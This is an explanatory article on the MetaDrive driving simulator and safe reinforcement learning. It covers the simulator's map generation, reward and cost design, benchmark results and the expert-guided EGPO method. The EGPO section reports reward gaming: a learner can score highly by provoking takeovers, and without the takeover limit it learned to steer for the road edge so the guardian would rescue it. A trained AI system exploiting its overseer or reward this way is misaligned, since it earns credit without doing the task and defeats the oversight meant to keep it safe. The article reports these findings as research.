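# MetaDrive, a procedural driving simulator used to test safe reinforcement learning

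## How MetaDrive builds driving scenarios, and what training on many of them does

MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator for research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It generates roads, traffic and obstacles by algorithm from random parameters, a technique called procedural generation, whereas many driving simulators load a few hand-made towns. A scenario is one road map with its traffic and obstacles, and its random seed, the number that starts the random draws, is enough to reproduce it. Researchers can therefore train a driving program on some scenarios and test it on others that it was not trained on. MetaDrive also has a safety environment, which adds obstacles and reports crashes separately from the driving score, and this has made the simulator a common test for safe reinforcement learning.

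Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng and four colleagues in Hong Kong, Zurich and Los Angeles released MetaDrive in 2021, and a journal version of their paper followed in 2022. They were worried about overfitting, and noted in *MetaDrive* (2021) that a program that has learned to drive in one simulated town often fails in another. Existing simulators had too few maps to solve this problem. CARLA, for instance, renders light and weather in fine detail, but has a fixed set of streets. MetaDrive gives up this photorealism for speed and variety. Its physics is still fairly detailed, since it uses the Bullet physics engine to simulate the chassis, wheels and joints, whereas several lighter simulators move the car by a simple geometric formula.

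### Some terms from reinforcement learning

A policy is the function, here usually a neural network, that maps what the car senses to steering, throttle and brake. At each time step the policy outputs an action, and the simulator moves the world forward and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one drive, which ends when the car arrives, fails or runs out of time. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

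Two training algorithms appear repeatedly in work with MetaDrive. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, so it learns only from drives by the current version of the policy. In the setup of Li and colleagues, it gathers 8,000 steps, updates the network, then collects new ones. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy. It stores up to a million past steps and keeps learning from them, so it generally needs less driving to reach the same level of skill.

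Some methods train only on recorded driving. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning to copy the actions in the recordings, whether good or bad. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to favor actions that led to better results.

Safety calls for one more signal. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward *r*, a cost *c* and a cost limit *d*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) For an episode of *H* steps, the task is to find the policy that solves

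maximize E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H] subject to E[*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_H] ≤ *d*

where E stands for the average over many episodes. In MetaDrive the cost comes mainly from crashes. A car that never moves may satisfy the constraint, and it earns next to nothing. The limit also applies to the average and not to each drive: with *d* = 1, a policy that runs up a cost of 3 in one drive and 0 in the next two still complies.

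### From road blocks to a finished scenario

Four components, called managers, build a scenario in turn. The map manager supplies the road network. The traffic manager adds other vehicles and gives each a destination and a way of driving. The object manager scatters cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road. Last, the agent manager places the car the learner controls, and passes observations and rewards to the training algorithm. At each step of the drive, the simulator gets an action from every moving object's controller, applies the actions and advances the physics.

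Li and colleagues call MetaDrive compositional because its managers are interchangeable. A researcher can put rule-driven traffic on a road map from a recorded dataset, or add the safety environment's obstacles to a map that had none. A multi-agent manager puts 10 to 40 learning cars on one map, in settings such as roundabouts, tollgates and parking lots.

MetaDrive builds procedural maps from road blocks. A block may be a straight road, a curve, a ramp, a fork where lanes merge or split, a roundabout, a T-intersection or a four-way intersection. Li and colleagues represent each block as a graph, with lanes as edges and the points where lanes join as nodes. Each block has spawn points for vehicles and sockets, which are short stretches of straight road at its ends where other blocks can attach. A roundabout has four sockets and a T-intersection has three. Each block type also has a parameter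 space, which sets the permitted ranges for properties such as lane width, number of lanes and curvature, so two curves in the same map can differ.

An algorithm called Block Incremental Generation joins the blocks. The user sets the number of blocks, *n*, and the maximum number of tries for each block, *T*. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If the network already has *n* blocks, return it as the finished map.
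2. Draw a block type, with equal odds for every type, and draw the block's parameters from the permitted ranges.
3. Pick one socket on the new block and one on the existing network, and rotate the new block so that the two line up.
4. Test whether any lane of the new block crosses a lane already in the network. If so, discard the block and draw another.
5. If nothing crosses, attach the block and repeat the procedure for the next one.

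After *T* failed tries in a row, the algorithm removes the last block it attached and looks for a different one. This backtracking matters because a block can fit and still leave no room for the blocks that must follow.

To build a map of three blocks, for example, the algorithm might first draw a straight road running east. It then draws a curve and attaches it to the road's eastern end. The curve bends sharply back to the left, so its open end points northwest, and the algorithm keeps it because it crosses nothing. The third draw is a four-way intersection. Attached to the curve's open end, the intersection would have a left arm running southwest across the first road, so the algorithm rejects it and draws again. This time it gets a straight road that continues northwest without crossing anything, which completes the map. If every try for the third block had failed, the algorithm would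 have removed the curve and resumed the search from the first road.

Users can fix the order of the block types and randomize only their parameters. Each type has a letter in the code, so "SCrRX" stands for a straight road, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection.

On procedural maps, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead, so they react to the learner. By default, they stay still until the learner's car comes near, which gives it more encounters per drive. In another mode, they drive from the start and reappear elsewhere after reaching their goals. In ten scenarios reported on the *Environments* page of MetaDrive's documentation, the default traffic density of 0.1 produced an average of 8.0 vehicles, and a density of 0.5 produced 43.4. The developers warn that the density setting has no obvious relation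 to the number of cars.

Using different seeds keeps training and test scenarios separate. In the documentation's example, the 1,000 training scenarios use seeds 1000 to 1999, and the 200 test scenarios use seeds 0 to 199. Other settings vary the number of lanes, their width and the type of car the learner drives. With these on, a sample of 50 training scenarios had 50 different lane widths and five types of car.

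The separation between training and test scenarios can fail without an error message. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a paper on using a vision-language model to warn a driving policy of danger, used test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 but left the number of scenarios at its default of 100. By the paper's account, the simulator divided each seed by 100 and used the remainder, so the test ran on scenarios 0 to 19, all of which were in the training set. Both methods had very high cost in about 40% of drives. The methods differed after the number of scenarios was changed to 10,000. This explanation cannot be complete, because dividing the test seeds by 10,000 also leaves remainders of 0 to 19, which would select the same scenarios. A log of the scenarios that actually loaded is better evidence that the test was separate from training than the seed numbers in a configuration file.

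### What the car senses and what earns reward

The standard observation is a list of numbers. Most of them are 240 readings from a simulated lidar, a laser range finder. Each reading gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 meters, scaled to between 0 and 1. Other numbers describe the car's own state, including its steering, heading, speed and distance to the left and right edges of the road. The rest give the relative positions of the next checkpoints on the route, which are about 50 meters apart. Cameras and a top-down map are also available, but Li and colleagues found that policies learned faster from the list of numbers.

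The reward for each step has three terms:

*R* = *c*₁(*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₋₁) + *c*₂(*v*ₜ / *v*_max) + *R*_end

Here *d*ₜ is the car's position along its lane at step *t* (unrelated to the cost limit *d*), *v*ₜ is its speed and *v*_max is 80 km/h. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists the default weights as *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 0.1. A car that gains one meter in a step at 40 km/h earns 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05. *R*_end is zero until the last step, when it replaces the other two terms. It is +10 if the car reaches its destination and −5 if it leaves the road or hits a vehicle or an object.

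With these weights, progress along the road is by far the largest source of reward. The penalty for a crash is about equal to the reward for driving five meters. In the ordinary environment, a crash also ends the episode, so the car loses all the reward from the rest of the route, which is a larger loss than the penalty itself. The total reward also depends on the length of the route, so a mediocre drive on a long map can score higher than a perfect one on a short map. Li and colleagues therefore judge generalization by the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination, and by the rates of crashing and driving off the road.

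### Training on one map and on many

The paper's central experiment varies only the number of procedural maps in the training set. Li and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with SAC on training sets of different sizes, five times each with different random seeds, and then tested the policies on maps outside the training set.

With one training map, the policies did far better on that map than on new ones. As the number of training maps grew, the test success rate kept rising, crashes and departures from the road became much rarer, and the gap between training and test closed. This held for both algorithms, though SAC trained more steadily. The results date from 2022 and the algorithms are older, but the experiment was a sound test of the effect of adding training maps, since only their number changed and the test maps came from the same generator. The results show that a policy can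 learn to drive on the kinds of roads the generator produces. The team found the same pattern for safety, where policies trained on few scenarios crashed more in new ones.

Such a policy mostly could not handle roads from outside the family. Li and colleagues imported scenarios that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had recorded in real traffic, using 1,000 for training and 100 others for testing. Much as with procedural maps, policies trained with SAC on more of these recorded scenarios did better on the recorded test set. With more than 100 training scenarios, they scored slightly higher in testing than in training. The team suspects an artifact, because people had carefully picked the test scenarios, while the unfiltered training set contained some invalid ones.

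The researchers then tested the PPO policies from the procedural experiment on the Waymo test scenarios, which use recorded roads. Training on more procedural maps did not improve the policies' performance there.

A further test mixed the two sources in training sets of 100 scenarios, with 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent recorded by Waymo and the rest from the generator. The success rate on the Waymo test set rose with the share of recorded scenarios. Since every training set was the same size, the gain must come from the kind of scenario, not the number. Success during training fell as the share of recorded scenarios rose, which suggests that they were harder.

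Li and colleagues read these results as evidence of a sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to reality. The term fits part of what they measured, but the Waymo scenarios were still simulations, with the same physics engine and idealized lidar. Only the shape of the roads and the paths of the other vehicles came from reality. Generated traffic reacts to the learner, whereas the recorded cars in these tests followed their original paths whatever the learner did. That difference alone would hurt the performance of a policy used to drivers who brake for it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the roads from the effect of the traffic. It also does not measure the gap that a physical car would add, with its noisy sensors and worn tires. The developers warn that a policy from MetaDrive could cause accidents in a real vehicle.

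### The software in 2026

Version 0.4.3, the highest listed in pepy.tech's download statistics for *metadrive-simulator*, made up 71.1% of downloads in the latest quarter on record. Much older versions are still being downloaded, and 0.2.6.0 alone accounted for 6.9%. This makes published scores harder to compare, because Li and colleagues got different figures on one of their own benchmarks after updating the simulator.

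MetaDrive now loads recorded scenarios through ScenarioNet, a system for managing traffic scenarios from the same group. According to MetaDrive's project page, ScenarioNet covers the Waymo, nuPlan and L5 datasets. The PyPI package description, *An open-ended driving simulator with infinite scenes*, also lists nuScenes. According to that description, cars can either replay their recorded paths or react.

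MetaDrive now has pedestrians as well. The MetaDrive paper listed the lack of pedestrians and cyclists as a limitation, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark for driving policies, still lists both as missing. This is out of date for pedestrians, since the current documentation includes a penalty for hitting a person in recorded scenarios and lists a collision with a person among the events that end an episode.

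The paper reported 300 frames a second with one learning car and ten rule-driven ones, while MetaDrive's documentation now lists up to 1,500 on a standard PC. The documentation's front page does not state the traffic or the hardware behind that number, so the two figures don't reliably show how much faster the simulator has become. Each process can hold only one instance of the simulator, so researchers who need more training data run many processes in parallel. Li and colleagues put the practical number at over 100.

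Newer simulators avoid this by keeping many scenarios in the memory of one graphics processor and advancing them together. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, measured MetaDrive and their own batched simulator on the same machine, counting one step for each policy-controlled car. MetaDrive peaked at about 1,390 steps a second. SceneFactory reached 19,250, roughly 14 times as many, with 256 worlds of 16 cars each. Simulators with simpler physics run much faster. GPUDrive exceeds a million steps a second, and PufferDrive is faster still. Camera images can now be batched too. The simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an extension of PufferDrive, renders them for thousands of environments at once.

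That speed has a drawback when a policy moves to a different simulator. GPUDrive simulates cars with a bicycle model, which treats a car as two wheels on a rigid frame and leaves out suspension and sideways slip. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on such a model and another on full physics, with the same scenes and rewards, and tested each policy on both.

| Physics in training | Physics in the test | Reached the goal | Collided |
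|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle model | Full physics | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Full physics | Full physics | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| Full physics | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% |

Zhu and colleagues stress that skill learned under full physics carries over to the simpler model. The goal rate does carry over, but nearly half of the cars trained that way hit another vehicle, and they could still count as successes because the test let cars drive on after a collision. For safety research, then, transfer looks poor in both directions, and there is a case for a slower simulator whose cars have suspension and tires that slip. MetaDrive's remaining advantage over SceneFactory, which builds its roads from Waymo recordings, is that it can also generate an unlimited number of new maps.

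## How the safety environment counts crashes, and what the first tests showed

In MetaDrive's safety environment (SafeMetaDriveEnv in the code), a crash adds to the cost but does not end the drive, so one drive can include several crashes. The obstacles include warning triangles, cones and broken-down cars.

The accident_prob setting, which runs from 0 to 1, controls the density of obstacles. On a five-curve map in MetaDrive's documentation, a value of 0.1 produced 12 obstacles and a value of 1.0 produced 27. Maps and traffic work as in the ordinary environment.

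The developers let the car continue after a crash because they want to study how safely it behaves in extremely dangerous surroundings, and because they found that ending episodes too often makes training too hard to complete. On a road full of obstacles, an untrained policy would rarely reach the end of the map if its first crash ended the episode. The episode still ends if the car leaves the road.

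### From a collision to a number

At each step, the cost function in MetaDrive's documentation makes up to three checks and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the car has left the road, the cost is 1.
2. If the car is hitting another vehicle, the cost is 1.
3. If the car is hitting an object, the cost is 1.

Otherwise the cost is 0. A car that hits a cone and a van in the same step therefore receives a cost of 1, not 2. Users can change each of the three costs, but should keep them positive. One example in the documentation sets the cost for hitting objects to −5. This would be a mistake in training, because every cone the car hit would offset the cost of other crashes.

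The paper by Li and colleagues describes a broader rule, under which a collision with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building adds a cost of 1 at every time step. The documented function doesn't check for sidewalks or buildings. It doesn't check for pedestrians either, although the default settings include a cost of 1.0 for hitting one.

The two accounts also differ on what happens when contact lasts for several steps. By default a step covers a tenth of a second, so a brief scrape can span five steps. The paper's wording implies that the cost is added at each of the five. The documentation suggests that users add up the steps with a vehicle crash to find how many cars the learner hit, which works only if each car is counted once. The cost function doesn't show which account is right, because it only reads flags that other code sets.

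Later results support the paper's version, at least for some collisions. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained policies in MetaDrive with a standard safe-learning method, and 14% to 32% of the test drives had a cost above 100. The maps had only three to seven blocks of road, so a car could hardly hit a hundred separate things. Most of that cost probably came from cars that stayed in contact with something for many steps.

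A crash also lowers the reward. The ordinary environment's penalty of −5 still applies, and because the drive continues, it applies again in every step with a crash. The returns in Tetteh and Fleming's tests are consistent with this. On their hardest maps, the standard policies averaged −653 per drive, which would take at least 130 penalized steps at −5 each. Since the reward and the cost both penalize crashes, the reward discourages crashing even for a policy that ignores the cost.

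Suppose that a car drives for 20 seconds, or 200 steps, at 40 km/h. It clips a cone for one step, later scrapes a broken-down van for five steps, and runs off the road in the last step. Each of these steps adds 1 to the episodic cost, for a total of 7. If each incident counted only once, the cost would be 3. The other 193 steps earn about 1.16 each for progress and speed, or 224 in total, and the seven bad steps subtract 35. The drive ends with a respectable-looking reward of about 189, but its cost is seven times the limit of 1 that Li and colleagues used in their benchmark.

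The count ignores the speed of impact. A car that hits a van at 80 km/h and bounces clear within one step adds 1 to the count, while a car that presses against the van at walking pace for three seconds adds 30. Hitting a cone counts as much as hitting an occupied vehicle. Running off the road, perhaps the worst outcome in reality, adds 1 and ends the drive, so nothing more can be added.

The environment assigns no cost to near misses, even when a car passes a van with five centimeters to spare. This makes learning harder because, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, the cost gives no direct sign of danger until contact. Many safe-learning methods train a second network to predict future cost. This network can learn to associate the moments before a crash with the crash, but it needs crashes to learn from.

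### Training with a cost

The simplest way to use the cost is reward shaping, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and then trains as usual. The weight is fixed, so training does not adjust it to meet a particular limit. If the weight is too low, the car learns to make progress even when that means crashing, and if it is too high, the car may hardly move.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. Li and colleagues write the problem as

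max over *θ*, min over *λ* ≥ 0 of E[*R* − *λ*(*C* − *d*)]

where *θ* stands for the parameters of the policy, *R* and *C* for the total reward and total cost of an episode, *d* for the cost limit and *λ* for the multiplier, which sets the weight on cost. The policy tries to make the expression large. The multiplier moves to make it small, so it grows while the average cost is above *d* and shrinks toward zero while the cost is below. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

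*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*J* − *d*))

Here *J* is the average episodic cost of recent drives and *η* is a small step size. With *η* = 0.01, a limit of 1 and an average cost of 3, each update adds 0.02 to the multiplier. After 100 such updates, the multiplier has risen by 2, so a step with a crash lowers the policy's reward by two more units than before, about the reward for driving two meters. If the average cost then falls to 0.5, the multiplier shrinks by 0.005 per update.

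This rule tends to oscillate because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It grows as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The multiplier is then too large, which makes the policy overcautious. As the multiplier slowly shrinks, the policy takes more risks until the cost exceeds the limit again.

To damp these swings, Li and colleagues gave their Lagrangian version of SAC a PID controller, a device from control engineering that Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel had applied to the multiplier in 2020. It sets the multiplier from three quantities:

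*λ* = max(0, *K*_P × excess + *K*_I × accumulated excess + *K*_D × change in cost)

The excess is *J* − *d*, and the three *K*s are constants. The middle term (the integral, hence the I) does what the plain rule does. The proportional term falls as soon as the cost falls, which reduces the pressure on the policy before it becomes too cautious. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost starts to climb, even if the cost is still below the limit.

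Before each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then takes the step with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. It keeps the steps small because the estimates hold only near the current policy. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO prioritizes lowering the cost.

### The 2022 benchmark

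Li and colleagues compared these methods on procedural maps with scattered obstacles. The online methods, which learn by driving in the simulator, each trained for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving at the default step length. The cost limit was 1 for the Lagrangian methods and CPO. The team repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds and tested the policies on maps not used in training.

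Two other policies learned only from recordings of about 36,000 steps of human driving, or roughly an hour. The human drivers reached their destination in 97% of drives. One policy used behavior cloning, and the other used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that gives low value estimates to actions that the recordings don't contain. The ± figures below are the spread the paper reports.

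| Method | Reward | Episodic cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327.1 ± 7.3 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 80.1% ± 4.0 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197.3 ± 16.2 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 20.7% ± 5.2 |
| SAC, Lagrangian with PID | 324.2 ± 14.5 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 71.4% ± 10.3 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 269.5 ± 22.5 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 47.7% ± 11.4 |
| CPO | 194.1 ± 108.9 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 21.0% ± 29.0 |
| Behavior cloning | 101.6 ± 16.1 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 1% ± 3 |
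| CQL | 156.4 ± 31.9 | 6.82 ± 5.1 | 11% ± 7 |

Every online method exceeded the cost limit of 1 in the test. This was expected for reward shaping, which doesn't enforce a limit, but the three methods designed to stay within the limit exceeded it by 71% to 90%. Li and colleagues report that Lagrangian SAC satisfied the constraint during training, but its cost on new maps was nearly twice the limit.

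The Lagrangian method still lowered the cost compared with reward shaping. With SAC, the cost fell by 44% and the reward by less than 1%. The success rate fell by about nine percentage points, although the spread between runs was of a similar size. With PPO, the Lagrangian version had both a lower cost and more than twice the success rate. Perhaps reward shaping's fixed weight suited PPO badly, but the paper does not explore why.

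CPO has the lowest cost of the online methods, but this overstates its safety. Its policies completed only about a fifth of their drives, and a car that covers less road has fewer chances to crash. Reward is a rough measure of distance here, at about one unit per meter. Per 100 units of reward, CPO had a cost of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for Lagrangian SAC. CPO's success rate also varied widely between runs, with a spread larger than its average.

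Behavior cloning is the most extreme example of this problem. It was the only method to average a score of 1 or less, but it almost never reached its destination. If the 2022 version counted leaving the road, as the documented function does, a policy that ran off the road in nearly every drive but rarely hit anything would get about this score.

In the last two rows, CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, had a success rate of 11%, against 1% for behavior cloning, which learns by imitation. But CQL also had the highest cost in the table, almost seven times that of behavior cloning. Li and colleagues conclude from these results that offline reinforcement learning beats imitation by a large margin when data are limited, which is hard to accept as it stands for a safety benchmark. Both methods do have the advantage of training offline, without any crashes in the simulator.

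Crashes during training matter too, because a robot that learns in the real world would actually crash. Reward-shaped SAC learned fastest, but its episodic cost peaked while it was improving most, a peak that Lagrangian SAC avoided.

### Low cost in training, high cost on new maps

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether safe behavior learned on the training maps carries over to unseen maps. They trained PPO with reward shaping and PPO with the Lagrangian method on training sets of different sizes, then compared the episodic cost in training with the cost on unseen maps. With few training maps, both methods had a high test cost even when the training cost was low. Larger training sets lowered the test cost.

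This is the same kind of overfitting as in the driving experiments, but it is especially harmful for a method with a cost limit, because the multiplier responds only to the cost on the training maps. Once the policy has learned where the obstacles are on a few roads, its cost drops below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and nothing pushes the policy to become more careful in general. Reward shaping failed in the same way, so the narrow training set is more to blame than the Lagrangian method. A low training cost is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the policy was trained on many varied maps.

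### Later tests of online methods

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-learning methods on driving tasks, provided more algorithms for MetaDrive. One, the safety layer, corrects a risky action before the car carries it out. Another, Recovery RL, switches to a separate policy when danger is high. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used MetaDrive alongside three suites of simulated robot tasks.

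Tetteh and Fleming published the most detailed recent numbers in September 2026. They trained Lagrangian PPO for a million steps, twice as many as in 2022, and set the cost limit at 25 instead of 1. They also tried to warn the learner of danger using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. During training, the policy got a small bonus when the view from the car resembled descriptions of safe driving, but it did not receive the images as input. A second signal from CLIP fed into the multiplier but barely changed it.

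The three settings differ in traffic and map size. The table shows the share of test drives with a cost above the limit of 25, and the share with a cost above 100.

| Setting | Traffic density | Road blocks | Above 25, standard | Above 25, with CLIP | Above 100, standard | Above 100, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 3 | 18.0% | 38.7% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 0.2 | 5 | 32.8% | 36.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
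| Hard | 0.35 | 7 | 39.2% | 26.0% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The standard method exceeded even this looser limit in two of the three settings. On Hard, 31.6% of drives had a cost above 100, so the average over all drives must be above 31.6, even if the rest had zero cost. By the same calculation, the average on Medium is above 26.

Poor generalization may explain less of this than it did in 2022, because the test scenarios came from the same pool of 10,000 that the team used for training. It could still play a part, because a million steps amount to 10,000 drives of only ten seconds each, so training may never have included many of the scenarios in the pool.

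CLIP reduced the share of drives with a cost above 100 by 12.2 percentage points on Hard (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8), but increased it by 18.7 points on Easy. Tetteh and Fleming could not identify the cause of the increase. Part of the improvement on Hard may come from cars that barely moved. With CLIP, 28.6% of drives there had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the standard method.

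The same two researchers had reported a different pattern three months earlier in *Seeing Before Colliding*. CLIP reduced the share of drives above 100 on Medium from 41% to 26% but brought no improvement on Easy or Hard. They described the test scenarios as held out from training. In the September paper, whose test seeds start at the same number, they acknowledge that the simulator maps all of those seeds back into the training pool. They also report no benefit on Medium.

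Random variation between training runs probably explains some of the reversal. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, the share of drives above 100 changed by 7 to 8 percentage points. Each method had only three to ten training runs per setting, so a gap of that size between two methods is weak evidence that one is safer.

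## Training with an expert or a person ready to take over

A policy has to crash before it can learn from a crash penalty. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, counted safety violations in MetaDrive over a million steps of training. Even Lagrangian SAC, which had the fewest of the reinforcement learning methods they compared, had about 1,840. Lagrangian PPO had about 11,640.

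*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces EGPO, a training method meant to prevent crashes the way an instructor does for a student driver. A guardian watches the learner drive and takes over when the learner's action looks wrong. Otherwise the learner explores freely, and it drives alone during testing.

### How EGPO works

The guardian has two parts: an expert, which is a policy that has already finished training, and a switch, which determines who drives. Each step goes as follows:

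1. The learner proposes an action *a*, a pair of numbers for steering and for throttle or brake.
2. The switch computes *g*(*a* | *s*), the probability that the expert would choose this action in the current state *s*.
3. If *g*(*a* | *s*) ≥ *η*, where *η* is a fixed threshold, the car carries out the learner's action.
4. Otherwise the expert chooses an action, the car carries out that one, and the step adds 1 to a takeover cost.

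With *η* = 0 the expert never steps in, and the method reduces to ordinary SAC. With a very high *η* the expert does all the driving.

This arrangement has a loophole. The car drives well and collects reward while the expert is in control, so the learner can score highly by provoking takeovers. EGPO therefore limits them:

maximize E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*ĉ*ₜ] ≤ *D*

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *ĉ*ₜ is the takeover cost and *D* is the takeover limit, which Peng and colleagues set to 20. The discount factor *γ* is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. A Lagrangian multiplier with PID control enforces the limit. The problem doesn't include the crash cost, so the learner must learn from the expert what is dangerous.

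Takeovers also leave a gap in the data. SAC trains a network, the Q-function, to predict the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. When the expert takes over, the car never carries out the learner's proposal, so no data show what would have followed, and the network may rate the proposal too highly. EGPO borrows a remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), the offline method in the 2022 benchmark. The Q-function minimizes

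*β*(E[*Q*(*s*, *a*_learner)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*_expert)]) + ½E[(*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))²]

The first two terms use only takeover states. The first lowers the value of the learner's actions, and the second raises the value of the expert's. The third term covers all the driving and keeps each prediction close to *y*, which is roughly the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the learner tries to accelerate toward a cone and the expert brakes instead, the network might rate accelerating at 50 and braking at 45. With *β* = 3, the value in the paper, the first two terms then add 3 × (50 − 45) = 15 to the loss. Training reduces this by lowering the rating for accelerating and raising the one for braking.

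### A theorem about risk in training

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how dangerous training can be. They assume that in every state, the expert's chance of choosing an unsafe action is at most *ε*. The theorem is then

*V* ≤ *ε*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 + 1/*η* + *γK*/(1 − *γ*))

where *V* is the expected number of unsafe steps, discounted by *γ*, while learner and guardian share the driving. *K* measures how much freedom the switch leaves: it is the largest area of acceptable actions in any state. Steering and throttle each run from −1 to 1, so the full area is 4.

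For an expert that errs at most once in 1,000 steps (*ε* = 0.001), with *η* = 0.05, *γ* = 0.99 and *K* = 1, the bound is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12. *V* would be 100 if every step were unsafe, and below 0.1 if the expert drove alone. The bound is therefore 120 times the limit for the expert alone. If the expert errs once in 100 steps, the bound rises to 120, which is above the maximum of 100 and so provides no safety guarantee.

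The assumption is also hard to meet. When a car is already sliding into a van, every action is unsafe, so *ε* would have to be 1. A learner can get into such a state because the switch checks one action at a time. The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the learner's probability of any action is at most 1. That is true for discrete actions, but steering and throttle are continuous, and a probability density can be far higher than 1. A learner that concentrated on the few unsafe actions the switch accepts could exceed the bound. The measured crashes are better evidence for the guardian than the theorem is.

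### The 2021 experiment

Peng and colleagues trained each method on 100 scenarios for about 200,000 steps, with five random seeds, and tested it on 50 other scenarios without the guardian. Their expert was a Lagrangian PPO policy trained for much longer, with the crash cost doubled and extra penalties for dangerous actions. CQL and behavior cloning learned from 250,000 recorded steps of this expert's driving.

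| Method | Episodic cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.26 ± 0.57 | 86% ± 5 |
| EGPO | 0.56 ± 0.35 | 85% ± 5 |
| SAC, Lagrangian with PID | 2.21 ± 1.08 | 65% ± 14 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.03 ± 0.34 | 43% ± 21 |
| CQL | 0.24 ± 0.30 | 72% ± 11 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 57% ± 12 |

In the test, EGPO reached its destination about as often as the expert, with less than half the cost. Its episodic cost stayed close to zero during training. The learner may have had a lower test cost than the expert because the switch rejects actions the expert would rarely take, so the learner picks up the expert's habits without its occasional lapses. Behavior cloning had an even lower cost, but it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

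The evidence that EGPO learns efficiently is weaker than the table suggests, because the 200,000 steps leave out the expert's own training. A single batch of that training used 160,000 steps, four-fifths of EGPO's entire budget. Peng and colleagues give no total, but Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, trained a similar expert for 20 million steps, a hundred times EGPO's budget. Anyone who has such an expert could let it drive. EGPO saves training only if the expert already exists for some other reason or is a person.

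Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the takeover limit, the agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, where the expert had always rescued it in training. In the test, it never reached its destination. The cost was exactly 1.00 in every run, which suggests that running off the road counted as one violation in this version of the simulator.

The other changes lowered the success rate less. Using a switch with hand-written rules, which intervened when the car came too close to another vehicle or the roadside, reduced it to 57%. Replacing PID control with the plain multiplier update reduced it to 67%. Removing the conservative terms from the loss left it at 80%. It was 79% when the reward was set to zero throughout and the learner had only the takeovers to learn from. These last two results were within about one standard deviation of the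 full method's.

The quality of the expert mattered more. Peng and colleagues used two unfinished versions of the expert, with success rates of 60% and 30%, as guardians. The weaker the expert, the more the learner crashed in training and the less reward it earned in the test. They suspect that an unfinished expert takes over erratically, which disrupts the learner's training.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

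Lagrangian SAC had a success rate of 65% and a cost of 2.21 in the EGPO experiment, but 71.4% and 1.90 in Li and colleagues' 2022 benchmark. The difference is meaningless because the experiments differed in almost every other way, including their scenarios. Li and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps instead of 200,000. They used MetaDrive's standard reward, whereas the EGPO experiment gave +20 for arriving instead of +10 and otherwise rewarded only progress.

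CPO has the same reward, cost and success rate in both papers and in two later papers that list a million training steps. Separate runs under different settings would not agree to the second decimal, so at least some of these papers must have reused an earlier result.

Li and colleagues also misreport the EGPO experiment. To argue for offline reinforcement learning, they cite it as showing a 72% success rate for CQL and only 13% for behavior cloning. The EGPO paper's table gives behavior cloning a 57% success rate and an episodic cost of 0.13, so they may have read the wrong column. The actual gap in success rate is 15 percentage points, and behavior cloning had the lower episodic cost.

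### Replacing the expert with a person

A person can supervise the learner without first training for 20 million steps in the simulator. In a preliminary trial by Peng and colleagues, a staff member sat at a steering wheel, watched the learner drive and pressed a paddle to take over. After 15,000 steps, the learner succeeded in 90% of its test drives. Lagrangian SAC needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. The total cost during training was about 6 with the human guardian and over 450 with Lagrangian SAC. Behavior cloning, trained on 15,000 steps of the person's own driving, never succeeded. The trial involved only one person and one map, so it is weak evidence of how well the method generalizes.

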